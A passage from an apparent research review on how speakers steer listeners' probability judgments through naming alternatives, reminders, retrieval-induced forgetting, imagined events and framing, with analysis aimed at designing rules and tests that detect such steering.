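| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these has to happen, yet the averages add up to 164%. The physicians can't have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to attention. They think people give too much weight to whichever period the question mentions. In a third study with 149 medical students, half judged the chance that this patient would survive his hospital stay and the other half judged the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, as support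 theory predicts.

The noisy-recall model of Costello and Watts predicts the same pattern even if naming an outcome has no effect. In that model, the average answers for n outcomes that exhaust the possibilities add up to 100% plus (n − 2)d, where d is the chance of misreading a memory. The excess is zero for two outcomes and 2d for four. To reach 164%, the physicians would have to misread almost one memory in three. Even to reach 134%, the low end of the 95% confidence interval, they would have to misread one in six. Noise may explain some of the excess, but probably not all of it.

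The fourth study shows that naming a possibility can affect what people do as well as what they believe. Another 148 medical students read about a journalist with lupus who had a fever and a headache. One version said many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. The other also listed four more serious ones, such as an infection or bleeding inside the skull. 20% recommended a brain scan after reading the short version, and 32% did after reading the long one.

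Redelmeier and colleagues consider the objection that people take the mention of a diagnosis as a hint that it is likely. They reply that the Tel Aviv physicians knew colleagues were judging other outcomes, and that the effect also appears when people know the possibility was picked by chance. Neither reply applies to the brain scans, because a student could reasonably suppose that whoever wrote the longer list had some reason to worry.

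Insurance buyers are open to the same influence. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that the way a policy was framed led consumers to make hypothetical purchases that violate basic laws of probability. Paying more for cover against one cause of death than for otherwise identical cover against every cause would be one such violation. They also give examples from insurance markets that suggest people make the same mistakes with real money.

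Honest speakers can have this effect without meaning to. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers on recombinant DNA told the public about a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. The danger was hypothetical, but the debate grew heated and the more frightening scenarios got the most publicity. The researchers soon regretted raising the subject.

### One question with different examples

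In the fault-tree study and the study of the actress, naming a possibility also gave it a line of its own to fill in. Dasgupta and colleagues avoided this complication by asking for a single number in every condition. They told participants to imagine a friend who names one object in a scene, such as a pillow. The participants then estimated the probability that the scene also contained an object beginning with a certain letter. For the pillow, the question took one of three forms:

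- any object starting with A
- an armchair, an apple, an alarm clock or any other object starting with A
- an arch, an airplane, artichokes or any other object starting with A

All three cover the same objects. The second names examples that are typical of a scene with a pillow, and the third names atypical ones. Dasgupta and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to a database of scenes with hand-labelled objects. This let them compute how likely objects are to appear together and compare people's answers with those of their Markov chain.

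Experiment 1 had 59 participants, recruited online, who each answered nine questions, three of each form, with 20 seconds per question. Typical examples raised the estimates and atypical examples lowered them, and both effects were statistically clear. The decrease from atypical examples contradicts support theory.

Experiment 2 tested whether the effect comes from the words themselves. For the letter B, the friend named either a pillow or a tap, and the question included either "bed skirt, bedspread" or "bucket, bread". Bread and buckets are typical near a tap but atypical near a pillow. Two other letters had similar pairs. Each of the 180 participants answered one question with typical examples, one with atypical examples and one with none.

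Atypical examples again lowered the estimates, whichever object the friend had named. The same two words could therefore lower a judgment in one scene and not in another, so a checker can't rely on a list of words that lower judgments. But typical examples didn't raise the estimates this time. In both sets of scenes, the estimates given after typical examples were statistically indistinguishable from those given in answer to the plain question.

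An earlier study had also failed to find the raising effect. Dasgupta and colleagues report that Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that atypical examples lower judgments, but that typical examples raise them only for categories with fuzzy boundaries. Even that rise disappeared without a single item, "guns that you can buy at a hardware store", for which the typical example was a staple gun. A person who hadn't been counting staple guns as guns would have begun considering a larger category after seeing the example.

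Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their experiments had a deadline and Sloman's did not. In their simulations of these scenes, the raising effect nearly disappears after fewer samples than the lowering effect does, so people with plenty of time might show only the lowering effect. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Experiment 2 produced no rise even though it used the same procedure as Experiment 1. The choice of examples may matter as much as the time available.

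### Less time and a busy memory

If a named example matters because it starts a short chain of samples, anything that shortens the chain should strengthen both effects. Experiment 3 repeated Experiment 1 with 62 new participants, who had 5 seconds for each question and earned more by answering quickly. In Experiment 4, 69 people had to remember three digits while they judged each probability.

The table below shows how much people's answers changed from the plain question, in standard deviations of the difference between a person's answers to the two forms. The figures are calculated from the reported test statistics, on the assumption that each test compared the same people's answers.

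| Experiment | Condition | Typical examples | Atypical examples | Fitted number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | +0.6 | −0.6 | 230 |
| 3 | 5 seconds | +0.6 | −0.6 | 170 |
| 4 | Digits to remember | +0.5 | −0.9 | 110 |

Both effects appeared in all three experiments, but their sizes didn't change together. By this measure, the shorter deadline changed neither effect. The memory task strengthened the lowering effect but didn't significantly change the raising effect. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the answers in Experiment 3 into fast and slow ones, the raising effect was stronger among the fast answers, and the lowering effect didn't differ significantly. Participants chose how fast to answer each question within the limit, so the fast and slow answers may also differ in other ways, such as how easy the questions were.

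The fall in the fitted number of samples, from 230 to 110, is weaker support for the theory than it appears. Dasgupta and colleagues fitted the number of hidden objects that a person considers in the scene at the same time, and it fell from 6 to 3 to 2. Since both numbers changed, the fits don't show how much of the difference between the experiments comes from shorter chains.

A checker also can't simply replace the five samples in the earlier examples with 230. Repeats count as samples in a chain, so 230 samples may include far fewer distinct hypotheses. The fits assume that the chain is equally likely to propose any hypothesis, rather than favoring ones similar to the current one. The experiments therefore support a chain that depends on its starting point, but they don't test whether people tend to move from one thought to a similar one.

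### Implausible alternatives, weak evidence and other people's suggestions

Three related findings from other laboratories fit the same explanation. Windschitl and Chambers (2004) studied one of these, the dud-alternative effect, in which people become more confident in an answer when they see implausible alternatives to it. Suppose a garage owner wants a customer to believe that the gearbox has failed. He could say that it is the gearbox, unless there's water in the fuel or a rat has chewed the wiring. Both alternatives are possible but so improbable that the gearbox seems more likely than if he had mentioned neither. The effect weakens when people have more time.

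Naming plausible alternatives should make the main answer seem less probable. In the study of the actress, people judged gastroenteritis less probable when the list included appendicitis and other reasonable diagnoses. Support theory explains this result, but it predicts that naming alternatives never makes the main answer seem more probable, so it can't explain the effect of duds. A rule requiring speakers to mention alternatives could therefore backfire if speakers could choose implausible ones.

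The simulated reasoner thought gastrointestinal disease less likely after learning of the grandmother's stomach cancer, and Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) found the same pattern in people. In this weak-evidence effect, evidence for a weak cause of an outcome can make the outcome seem less probable. They suggest that people concentrate on the weak cause and fail to think of stronger ones. The same message is therefore evidence for the outcome and steers people towards judging it less likely. Because these effects oppose each other, belief can change little overall even when the steering is large.

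The third finding is that people judge a set of hypotheses less probable if they thought of it themselves than if someone else presents it to them. Dasgupta and colleagues reproduced this in their simulated patient. They asked for the two respiratory diseases most likely to cause fever and fatigue, and the chain returned a cold and flu. It had also visited other illnesses, which lowered the probability it gave those two. A second chain, which started at a cold and flu because the question named them, tended to stay there and gave them a higher probability.

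Trust in whoever supplies the suggestions does not seem to be the whole explanation, because trust alone should have produced the same difference when people could see all the alternatives, and Koehler found none in that case. So a doctor who suggests two diagnoses will probably leave her patient more confident in them than if he had thought of them himself, unless she also shows him the other possibilities.

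### Which directions a rule can assume

The best-supported result is that people assign a possibility more probability when it is listed by name than when it falls under "other", and that they take some of the increase from the other named possibilities. Students, mechanics and doctors all did this. Knowing the subject reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A checker can therefore assume that naming a possibility raises its judged probability for both experts and lay people, but its estimate of how much has to depend on the listener.

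Someone writing a rule can also assume, with less confidence, that naming improbable members of a group lowers the group's judged probability. This happened in all four experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues and in the study by Sloman and colleagues. But the four experiments were run by one team using one guessing game about objects in scenes, so they give little evidence of how large the drop would be in a conversation about illness or money.

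Both results can apply to the same message. In the earlier example with three illnesses and five samples, a chain that starts at stomach cancer gives that illness at least one of the five samples, so its estimated probability is at least 20%, while the exact probability is 3%. The same chain underestimates the probability of gastrointestinal disease as a whole by almost nine percentage points. An insurance agent who names stomach cancer could make a customer too worried about stomach cancer and not worried enough about gastrointestinal disease. A rule has to specify which of these judgments it protects, or protect both.

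The effect of naming probable members of a group is less certain. Estimates rose in Experiments 1, 3 and 4 but not in Experiment 2, and Sloman and colleagues found no reliable rise. A rule should allow for anything from no effect to a clear rise, and a checker who needs to know the effect of a particular message will have to test it on people. The checker will also have to test the effect of time pressure. It may strengthen one effect without changing the other, so the checker can't multiply both by a fixed factor whenever a speaker says that time is short.

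## What reminders and vivid examples do

A speaker can also change a judgment by reminding listeners of their own experiences. When a waiter mentions the fish that a regular customer enjoyed in March, he tells her something she already knows, but she may now order it.

### One picture and one old bet

Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017), in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, tested whether a single reminder can have this effect. They started from a model of how people choose among options they have tried before. In the standard account, people keep a running average of what each option has paid, with recent payouts counting most. In the alternative that Bornstein and colleagues propose, a person recalls just one past payout for each option and compares those. The latest payout is the most likely to come to mind:

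P(recalling the payout from i choices ago) = α(1 − α)^(i − 1)

The fitted α averaged about 0.73, so a machine's latest payout had a 73% chance of being the one recalled, the payout before it 20%, and the one before that 5%.

Both accounts give an option the same value on average, but they predict different choices. Suppose a person thinking of one machine recalls a payout of 40 points with probability 60% and 90 points with probability 40%, and thinking of another always recalls 50. The first machine's average is 60, so someone who compares averages always prefers it. Someone who recalls one payout from each machine prefers the first only when they recall the 90, which is 40% of the time.

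Bornstein and colleagues fitted both models to the choices of 20 people, who each chose 300 times among four slot machines with drifting payouts. The one-sample model fitted better for all 20, and versions with more samples did no better. But a good fit doesn't show which payout a person recalled on a given choice, so a second experiment prompted people to recall particular memories.

This time people chose between two slot machines, one red and one blue, and each choice won or lost $5. The chance of winning on each machine drifted between 30% and 70%. Every choice also produced a "ticket", a photograph of an everyday object that appeared on no other choice. Over 130 choices, the program interrupted 32 times to show a photograph and ask whether the person had seen it before. Six of these photographs were new, and the other 26 came from earlier choices, on average 39 trials back. The question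 did not refer to the machine or the money.

If the photograph came from a winning bet on blue, people became more likely to choose blue next, and if that bet had lost, they became more likely to choose red. The effect was about as strong as that of a reward received two to three trials earlier. A running average can't explain this, because it keeps no record of single trials and the photograph brought no new payout.

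This is an unusually clean case of steering what people sample. A reasoner with perfect recall would already have taken the old bet into account. The program picked the photographs pseudorandomly, so nobody could treat one as a hint, as the medical students could with a longer list of diagnoses.

To include reminders in their model, Bornstein and colleagues added a probability that the reminded outcome becomes the sample. If that probability were 30%, and a person would otherwise recall a win for blue half the time, a reminder of a blue win would raise the chance of recalling one to 65% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). The effect is large because the choice depends on a single sample. The fits to guesses about objects in scenes needed more than a hundred samples, including repeats, so a checker can't assume that the number of samples is the same across tasks.

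The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary life either. The participants knew they would earn more if they remembered which machine and payout went with each photograph, and the instructions suggested a way to memorise these pairings. Bornstein and colleagues also excluded 9 of the 30 participants from the analysis, mostly for choosing the same machine nearly every time.

### What comes back with a memory

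Recalling one event can bring back others from the same setting. Bornstein and colleagues point to a follow-up study in which the setting of a recalled experience predicted what people recalled next. People chose among three decks of cards in six "rooms" of a virtual casino, each with its own background scene. They then moved to a seventh room with no scene, where photographs from the earlier rooms interrupted their choices. Each photograph came from the first ten choices in a room, after which the best deck usually changed. A photograph could therefore remind someone of a win with one deck in a room where another deck had mostly won.

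In the first experiment, the next choice followed both the recalled bet and the overall record of its room, and the room's record had the larger effect. In the second, conducted in a brain scanner, the room's record affected choices again, but the single bet had no significant effect. The more a photograph revived brain activity typical of viewing scenes, the more closely the next choice followed the room's record.

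A reminder can therefore work against the speaker. If a travel agent mentions the one good dinner of a client's miserable holiday, the client may then remember the rest of it. A checker who considers only the event the speaker mentioned may get the direction of the effect wrong.

Something unrelated to the choice can also make people rely more on memory in general. In *Memory States Influence Value-Based Decisions*, Duncan and Shohamy had people choose between cards worth up to a dollar, some of which they had chosen before. Just before each choice, people saw either a familiar or a new scene. Their choices followed the remembered values of the cards more closely after familiar scenes. The same happened in a second experiment, where the scene was part of a separate task and disappeared before the cards came up. Duncan and Shohamy suggest that familiar images put memory into a state that favours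 retrieval. This helped people here because the values they remembered were correct.

### What a reminder makes harder to recall

Recalling one thing can make related things harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. In a typical experiment, people study pairs such as fruit–orange, fruit–lemon and drinks–vodka. They then practise some of the pairs by completing cues like "fruit: or__". In a later test, they remember orange better, but they remember lemon worse than vodka, even though they practised neither lemon nor vodka.

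Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval*, combined 512 samples of participants. Where studies reported percentages, people recalled 8.5 percentage points fewer of the words like lemon than of the words like vodka. The gap was about 11 points in studies that let people recall the practised words first in the final test, and 4.5 points in studies that prevented it. Some of the forgetting therefore occurs because the words that come out first get in the way of the rest. (The order in which people retrieve reasons is also one explanation of framing effects.)

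Psychologists disagree about what causes the remaining forgetting. Under the competition account, practice strengthens the memory of orange, which then blocks lemon. Under the inhibition account, the effort to retrieve orange suppresses lemon. The answer may matter for a rule about steering. If competition is enough, telling a homeowner about one flood should make other floods harder to recall, just as asking her to remember it would. If inhibition is the cause, asking should cause more forgetting than telling. Murayama and colleagues describe an experiment by Ciranni and Shimamura in which rereading words strengthened them as much as retrieving them but caused no forgetting of related words. The combined evidence mostly favoured inhibition, though some of it was hard to reconcile with that account.

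Hints can have a similar effect. If people study a list of words and then see some of the words as an aid, they recall fewer of the others than people who get no aid. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) puts this loss at about half a standard deviation, and studies it reviews found the loss with as few as four hints and with passages of text. This could be one reason students who saw a pruned fault tree did not think of the missing causes. The printed branches may have made those causes harder to recall. But the students were drawing on general knowledge rather than a list they had just studied, and the evidence for general knowledge is mixed. One study found that naming some US states made it harder to recall the rest, and another found no such effect.

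For a specification, the most important version involves two people. In *Silence Is Not Golden*, Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007) had pairs of people study the same material. One person in each pair then recalled part of it while the other listened. In a final test, both speakers and listeners had forgotten related material that the speaker left out. This happened with word pairs, with stories, and when the two people talked freely. *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* extends the finding to people's memories of the September 11 attacks.

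Suppose a buyer has walked past a bus depot, and an estate agent then reminds her of the park and the bakery on the same street. She may now be less likely to think of the depot than if the agent had said nothing. Leaving something out can therefore steer a listener even when she already knows it. (Choosing which *new* facts to give her is a separate problem.) To detect this effect, a checker has to compare the agent's remarks with complete silence, because a comparison with remarks that omit only the depot would miss it.

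The memories most likely to be forgotten may be the ones that would otherwise come to mind first. In *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found forgetting in both speakers and listeners for common members of a category but not for rare ones. Abel and Bäuml (2015), however, point to work in which selective retrieval helped people recall the other items.

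### Imagined events

A speaker can also ask people to imagine an event that has never happened. John Carroll (1978) had people imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election, and afterward people thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested for a crime. In another test, they told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television, and had others hear about the same benefits and imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

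Counting samples explains these results, since an imagined win is one more sample in which the candidate wins, but it can't explain a result from Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985). They told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. One group's symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and another's were vague, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who had only read about the disease, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the vague symptoms thought they were less likely to.

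People apparently treat difficulty in imagining something as a sign that it is improbable. A checker who assumes that every vivid suggestion raises the judged probability will therefore sometimes be wrong, and a speaker could play down a risk by inviting listeners to imagine it in terms they can't picture. Atypical examples lower judged probability through a different mechanism, a drifting chain of hypotheses.

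### Extreme outcomes

People think of extreme outcomes too often even when nobody mentions them. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that this can be a sensible use of limited time, because overlooking a disaster does more harm than overlooking an ordinary outcome. In the simplest form of their model, a person samples each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by its distance from the average outcome, then gives extreme samples less weight to correct for this.

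Suppose a couple deciding whether to buy a burglar alarm have a 1% chance of losing £5,000 to a burglary in a given year, and otherwise lose nothing. Their expected loss is £50. A burglary differs from that by £4,950, and a year without one by £50. Multiplying each difference by its probability gives 0.01 × 4,950 = 49.5 and 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, so the couple will think of a burglary half the time, although its probability is only 1%.

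With enough samples, the correction brings their estimate back to £50, but it does little with only a few. If every sample is a burglary, there is no other outcome to weigh against it, and the estimate is £5,000. The average estimate is £2,500 with one sample, £1,275 with two, £222 with five and £69 with ten.

All this excess belongs to the silence baseline, because the couple would overestimate the loss without hearing from anyone. When their neighbour describes the broken glass, a checker should hold him responsible only for what he adds to the overestimate. Under the model, steering can also improve a judgment. If a friend reminds the couple that the street has been quiet for years, she adds an ordinary sample to a set that has too few.

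### Similar memories compete

Economists have put reminders and forgetting into a single formula. In the models of Bordalo and colleagues, a cue such as a question or a story brings memories to mind in proportion to how similar they are to it:

P(recalling memory m) = similarity of m to the cue / total similarity of all memories to the cue

Suppose a homeowner has two memories of burglaries and eight of quiet evenings, all equally similar to what he is thinking about. If his chance of recalling a memory is proportional to its similarity, he recalls a burglary 20% of the time. A story about broken glass then makes the burglary memories four times as similar to what he is thinking about. Their total similarity now equals that of the quiet evenings, so he recalls a burglary 50% of the time. The memories of quiet evenings haven't changed, but he recalls them less often because the burglary memories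 compete with them. Memory researchers call this interference.

True and relevant news can also act as a cue. Leung cites experiments by Bordalo and colleagues and by Enke and colleagues in which new information reminded people of similar past information, and they overreacted as a result. The news was evidence, but people had already taken the remembered information into account. In the experiments by Enke and colleagues, people overreacted when they had such memories to recall. The same sentence can therefore give two people the same evidence but steer one more than the other.

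Interference can also make people count one opinion several times. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles, 2022) models a reader who ignores a repeated message only if she remembers that its sender has already spoken. She remembers with probability m/(m + rT), where m is the number of earlier messages from that sender, T is the number from everyone else, and r is the strength of interference. With r = 1 and three earlier messages from the sender, she recognises the repetition 75% of the time if others have sent one message, but only 25% of the time if they have sent nine.

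Sassine and colleagues estimated the strength of interference using a photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. Participants read comments from eight or ten people, one of whom could appear up to six times, and estimated how many people saw each colour. What a person sees in the photograph doesn't change, so repeating a comment added no evidence. Yet when a comment appeared six times, participants overcounted by about one person on average.

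### A persuader who changes what people recall

The voter in Leung's model knows that a persuader is influencing his recall, and he corrects for it. He starts out believing there is a 50% chance that immigration harms the local economy. His memories are independent pieces of evidence, and no single one settles the question. He knows how informative they are and how likely he is to recall each kind, but not how many he has failed to recall.

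In the simplest case, the voter knows that he has exactly one memory. Suppose it has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, and he normally has a 60% chance of recalling it, whichever side it supports. The persuader raises the chance of recall to 90% if the memory suggests harm and cuts it to 30% if it doesn't.

| What the voter recalls | Chance without persuader | Belief in harm | Chance with persuader | Belief in harm |
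|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memory that suggests harm | 30% | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| A memory that suggests no harm | 30% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Nothing | 40% | 50% | 40% | 35% |

The average belief is 50% in both cases, because the fall to 35% when the voter recalls nothing cancels the persuader's gains. A voter who doesn't know about the persuader would stay at 50% in the last row, so his average belief would rise to 56%.

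Leung's main result is that the persuasion backfires on voters with few memories and works on those with many. Voters with many memories can become nearly certain of the wrong answer if the memories they recall favour it on average.

With the same numbers, we can calculate how many memories this takes if immigration is in fact harmless. Out of 100 memories, about 30 wrongly suggest harm and the voter recalls 27 of them, while 70 suggest no harm and he recalls only 21. Each recalled memory multiplies or divides the odds of harm by 7/3. If voters have ten memories on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the correction for missing memories divides the odds by 11. To cancel that, the voter has to recall about three more memories for harm than against it. He recalls only six more per hundred, so he needs about 47 memories, and almost nobody has that many when the average is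 ten. If the persuader could completely block the memories that suggest no harm, 16 would be enough, and about 5% of voters have at least 16.

A voter who suspects nothing makes no correction, so with 47 memories he would typically be 92% sure of the wrong answer, while the voter who corrects would be about 50% sure. In this example, the main danger comes from listeners not knowing that someone is influencing what they recall.

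Leung cites a meta-analysis of 263 studies of how people judge by the ease of recall, in which the usual effect reverses among experts and people with firm attitudes. This fits the prediction that listeners with many memories respond differently. Leung also mentions a retailer whose customers aged 65 and over were 5% of the total but accounted for 40% of its advertising's effect on purchases. This is weaker support, because older customers differ from younger ones in many ways besides how many memories they have.

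The result for voters with many memories also depends on how the number of memories varies from person to person. If a few people have vastly more than the rest, each recalled memory suggests that many others remain unrecalled. The correction then grows with the number recalled, and the persuasion may not work even on people with very many memories. A checker who uses this model therefore has to estimate whether the listener knows what the speaker is doing and how much she remembers about the subject.

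### Thinking longer and waiting longer

Thinking for longer should dilute a reminder that adds one sample, but it may not help when a reminder has made other memories harder to recall. Suppose a woman has equally many memories for and against buying a house and would normally recall half of each. If a conversation lowers her recall of the memories against by 8.5 percentage points, the average in the studies of retrieval-induced forgetting, then 55% of what she recalls will favour buying (50/91.5). Further samples come from the same depleted set, so her judgment settles at 55% instead of returning to 50%. Consistent with this, Pepe and colleagues found no significant relation between how long people had to recall a list and how much the hints harmed their recall, although they compared different studies, not the same people given more and less time.

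Knowing what to look for seems to help more. Participants in a study by Sassine and colleagues overcounted repeated comments less once they knew what question they would have to answer.

Hints harm recall less when more time has passed since learning, and after half an hour or more they sometimes help, perhaps because they remind people of the setting in which they learned the material. Most experiments on hints test people within minutes of learning, while a speaker usually reminds people of things that happened weeks or years ago. So a rule shouldn't assume that listing some of a listener's old memories will make her forget the others.

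How long a reminder's own effect lasts depends on how the mind uses it. If the recalled bet served only as a sample for one choice, its influence could end there, but if it also went into a running average, it would affect later choices. Bornstein and colleagues fitted a model that combined sampling with a running average, and the results didn't settle the question.

Stories influence beliefs for longer than statistics do. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people information about products either as a statistic or as a story about a single case. Statistics changed beliefs more at first, but a day later their effect had shrunk by 73% and that of stories by 32%. A story with an initial effect 40% as large as a statistic's would therefore have the same influence after a day (0.27/0.68).

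The stories also carried some evidence, so not all their influence was steering. But someone who hears a story and a statistic and decides the next day will give the story more weight relative to the statistic than she did when both were fresh, although she has learned nothing more about either. A checker who measures beliefs right after a conversation will miss this, so when the decision comes later, the rule has to apply to what the listener believes when she decides.

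## Whether a frame carries evidence

A doctor can tell a patient that 85% of people who have a new treatment survive for at least five years, or that 15% die within five years. Each statement implies the other, yet people rate the treatment more highly when they hear about the survivors. They may be drawing information from the wording, by reasoning that doctors mention survivors when a treatment does better than the usual one. A checker has to rule this out before classifying a framing effect as steering.

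Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast the two explanations using minced beef. The older one is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat". The newer one is that shoppers infer from a label of "25% fat" that mince usually contains less fat.

### Which reasons come to mind first

Query theory explains in more detail how a word could change a choice through memory. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) treat a choice as a series of questions that people ask their own memory. Someone comparing two plane tickets might first ask herself why she should take the more expensive one, and then why she should take the cheaper one. The first question usually produces more reasons because its answers partly block the answers to the second, just as recalling some words from a list makes others harder to recall. A frame can therefore change a choice by changing which question comes first.

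Researchers tested the theory on the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Ownership changed the order in which people thought of reasons, and the resulting balance of reasons helped explain the prices they gave. When people had to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the endowment effect disappeared. The effect arises from a difference in what people own, so it doesn't depend on a speaker's choice of words.

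Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) used query theory to study the effect of a label. They offered Americans a choice between identical products at different prices, such as a flight from New York to Los Angeles for $345 or $352. The extra money would fund efforts to reduce carbon dioxide. Some participants read that the surcharge was a carbon tax, and others read that it was a carbon offset. The table shows how many chose the more expensive product.

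| | "Offset", 245 people, four products | "Tax", same experiment | "Offset", 337 people, flight only | "Tax", same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

In the experiment with four products, the descriptions also gave different reasons for the charge. The tax would make prices reflect the true cost to society, while the offset would make an activity carbon neutral. In the flight-only experiment, the descriptions differed by a single word, and the pattern was the same.

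The people choosing flights listed their thoughts before they chose. Hardisty and colleagues scored the order as 2(MRc − MRe)/n, where MRc is the median position of thoughts favouring the cheaper ticket, MRe is the median position of thoughts favouring the more expensive one, and n is the number of thoughts. If someone lists two thoughts for the more expensive ticket and then one for the cheaper, the score is 2(3 − 1.5)/3, or 1. A score of −1 means all the thoughts for the cheaper ticket came first. With the word "tax", thoughts favouring the more expensive ticket came earliest among Democrats and latest among Republicans. With "offset", the parties did not differ significantly.

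People listed only 2.7 thoughts on average, so one more or one fewer could tip the balance. The order and balance of thoughts together accounted for about half the variation in choices, but they only partly explained why the parties responded differently to "tax". When Hardisty and colleagues took the thoughts into account, the coefficient for party fell from 0.82 to 0.59.

A third experiment, with 316 people, tested whether the order of thoughts causes the choice. Half had to list reasons for the more expensive ticket first, and the other half had to start with reasons for the cheaper one. The parties again differed over the tax when the instructions matched the order people would naturally follow, but party had no significant effect when the instructions reversed that order.

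This is evidence that order matters, but it has a serious weakness. Only 46% of Republicans told to begin with reasons for the taxed ticket did so, and the main analysis excluded people who did not follow the instructions. The Republicans who complied may have been those who minded the word "tax" least, in which case they would have shown a smaller effect in any order.

The experiment is also consistent with the information explanation. A reader might infer from "tax" that the charge would be compulsory, and this might be why she looks first for reasons to avoid it. Query theory describes how her thoughts produce the choice but doesn't address whether the word gave her good reason to have those thoughts.

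### What a choice of words reveals

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) defends the information explanation, which goes back to work by McKenzie and Nelson (2003) on how people describe a cup filled to the halfway mark. People were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had been full before than if it had been empty. Someone who hears "half empty" therefore has some reason to think the cup used to be fuller.

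Two logically equivalent frames can still give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call frames information equivalent only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to their own decision from the speaker's choice of frame.

Frames can also reveal what a speaker thinks. In an experiment by Duchon and colleagues (1989), people acting as supervisors gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. McKenzie and colleagues recount that Sher and McKenzie gave people background on either an impressive or an unimpressive team and asked them to describe its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention the number of successes if the team was impressive. So the supervisors in the earlier experiment responded to wording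 that, in ordinary conversation, would have told them something about the team.

The same reasoning applies to the patient. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the new treatment is better than the usual one. Suppose also that doctors say "85% survive" 80% of the time when a treatment is better and 40% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise say "15% die". (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule:

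P(better | "85% survive") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 67%

P(better | "15% die") = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 25%

The two answers differ by 42 percentage points, although the survival rate is the same and the patient has not forgotten or overlooked anything. The doctor's choice of words therefore counts as evidence. How much she can learn from it depends on what she already knows. If she knows the survival rate for the usual treatment, she can't learn from the wording which treatment is better on that measure, though she may still learn the doctor's opinion.

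Many people think it is sensible to respond to frames. McKenzie and colleagues described a patient whose doctor could say either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of the participants thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording. In another experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when the label said "85% lean" than when it said "15% fat". After seeing the labels together and learning that the beef was identical, only 15% of participants changed a rating.

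These answers show that people will defend a framing effect, but not that inference caused it, since they may have thought of the justification afterwards. The beef question also suited the information explanation unusually well, because it was about how lean the meat was compared with other beef on the market, which a seller's choice of label might reveal.

### The random-frame test

If a coin chooses the wording, the wording can't reveal anything about the treatment. Each frame is then equally likely whether or not the treatment is better, so both probabilities in the calculation become 0.5 and the patient stays at 50%. Effects of retrieval should remain, because "die" can bring the same thoughts to mind whoever or whatever chose it. Most framing experiments already assign frames at random, but that isn't enough if the participants don't know it. They may interpret the wording as they would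 interpret a doctor's. A test has to make the random choice visible:

1. Choose two complete descriptions that imply each other, and give every listener the same background facts.
2. Let some listeners receive a description from a speaker who is free to choose. Let others watch a coin choose the description, and tell them that the choice reveals nothing about the subject.
3. Within each group, compare the judgments of people who received different frames.
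4. Ask another group, who know the same facts but receive no new description, for the same judgment at the same time. Their answers provide the silence baseline.
5. Ask the listeners afterwards whether they believed that the coin chose the wording, and whether they thought the wording told them anything.

Suppose the frames produce a gap of 20 percentage points when the speaker chooses the frame and 12 points when a coin flip determines it. About 8 points then depend on the speaker's freedom to choose, and the other 12 may be steering.

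Some of those 12 points may still be inference if listeners don't fully believe that a coin chose the wording. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. The probability of hearing "85% survive" is then 65% if the treatment is better and 45% if it isn't. Her probability that the treatment is better is 59% after hearing this frame and 39% after the other, a gap of 20 points without any steering.

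The announcement can also hide steering if it reveals that the alternative wording was "15% die". Listeners in the survival group will then think about deaths too, which may weaken the retrieval effect the test is meant to measure. It is safer to say only that a coin chose between two equivalent descriptions.

Even after a clean result, the remaining effect could come from what people retrieve or from a habit of inference. People who have learned from a lifetime of conversation what "half empty" usually means may keep making the inference after a coin has made it pointless. Either would go beyond the evidence, but only an effect on retrieval fits the sampling models. To tell them apart, an experimenter could combine the coin with Hardisty and colleagues' instructions to list reasons in a particular order. If reversing the order removes the remaining effect, retrieval is the likelier cause.

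### What such tests have found

Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, came close to this test. In six experiments with 1,211 people, they studied frames such as "a 90% chance of winning" and "a 10% chance of losing". They varied how free the speaker seemed to be in choosing the frame, and whether the speaker and listener were collaborating or competing.

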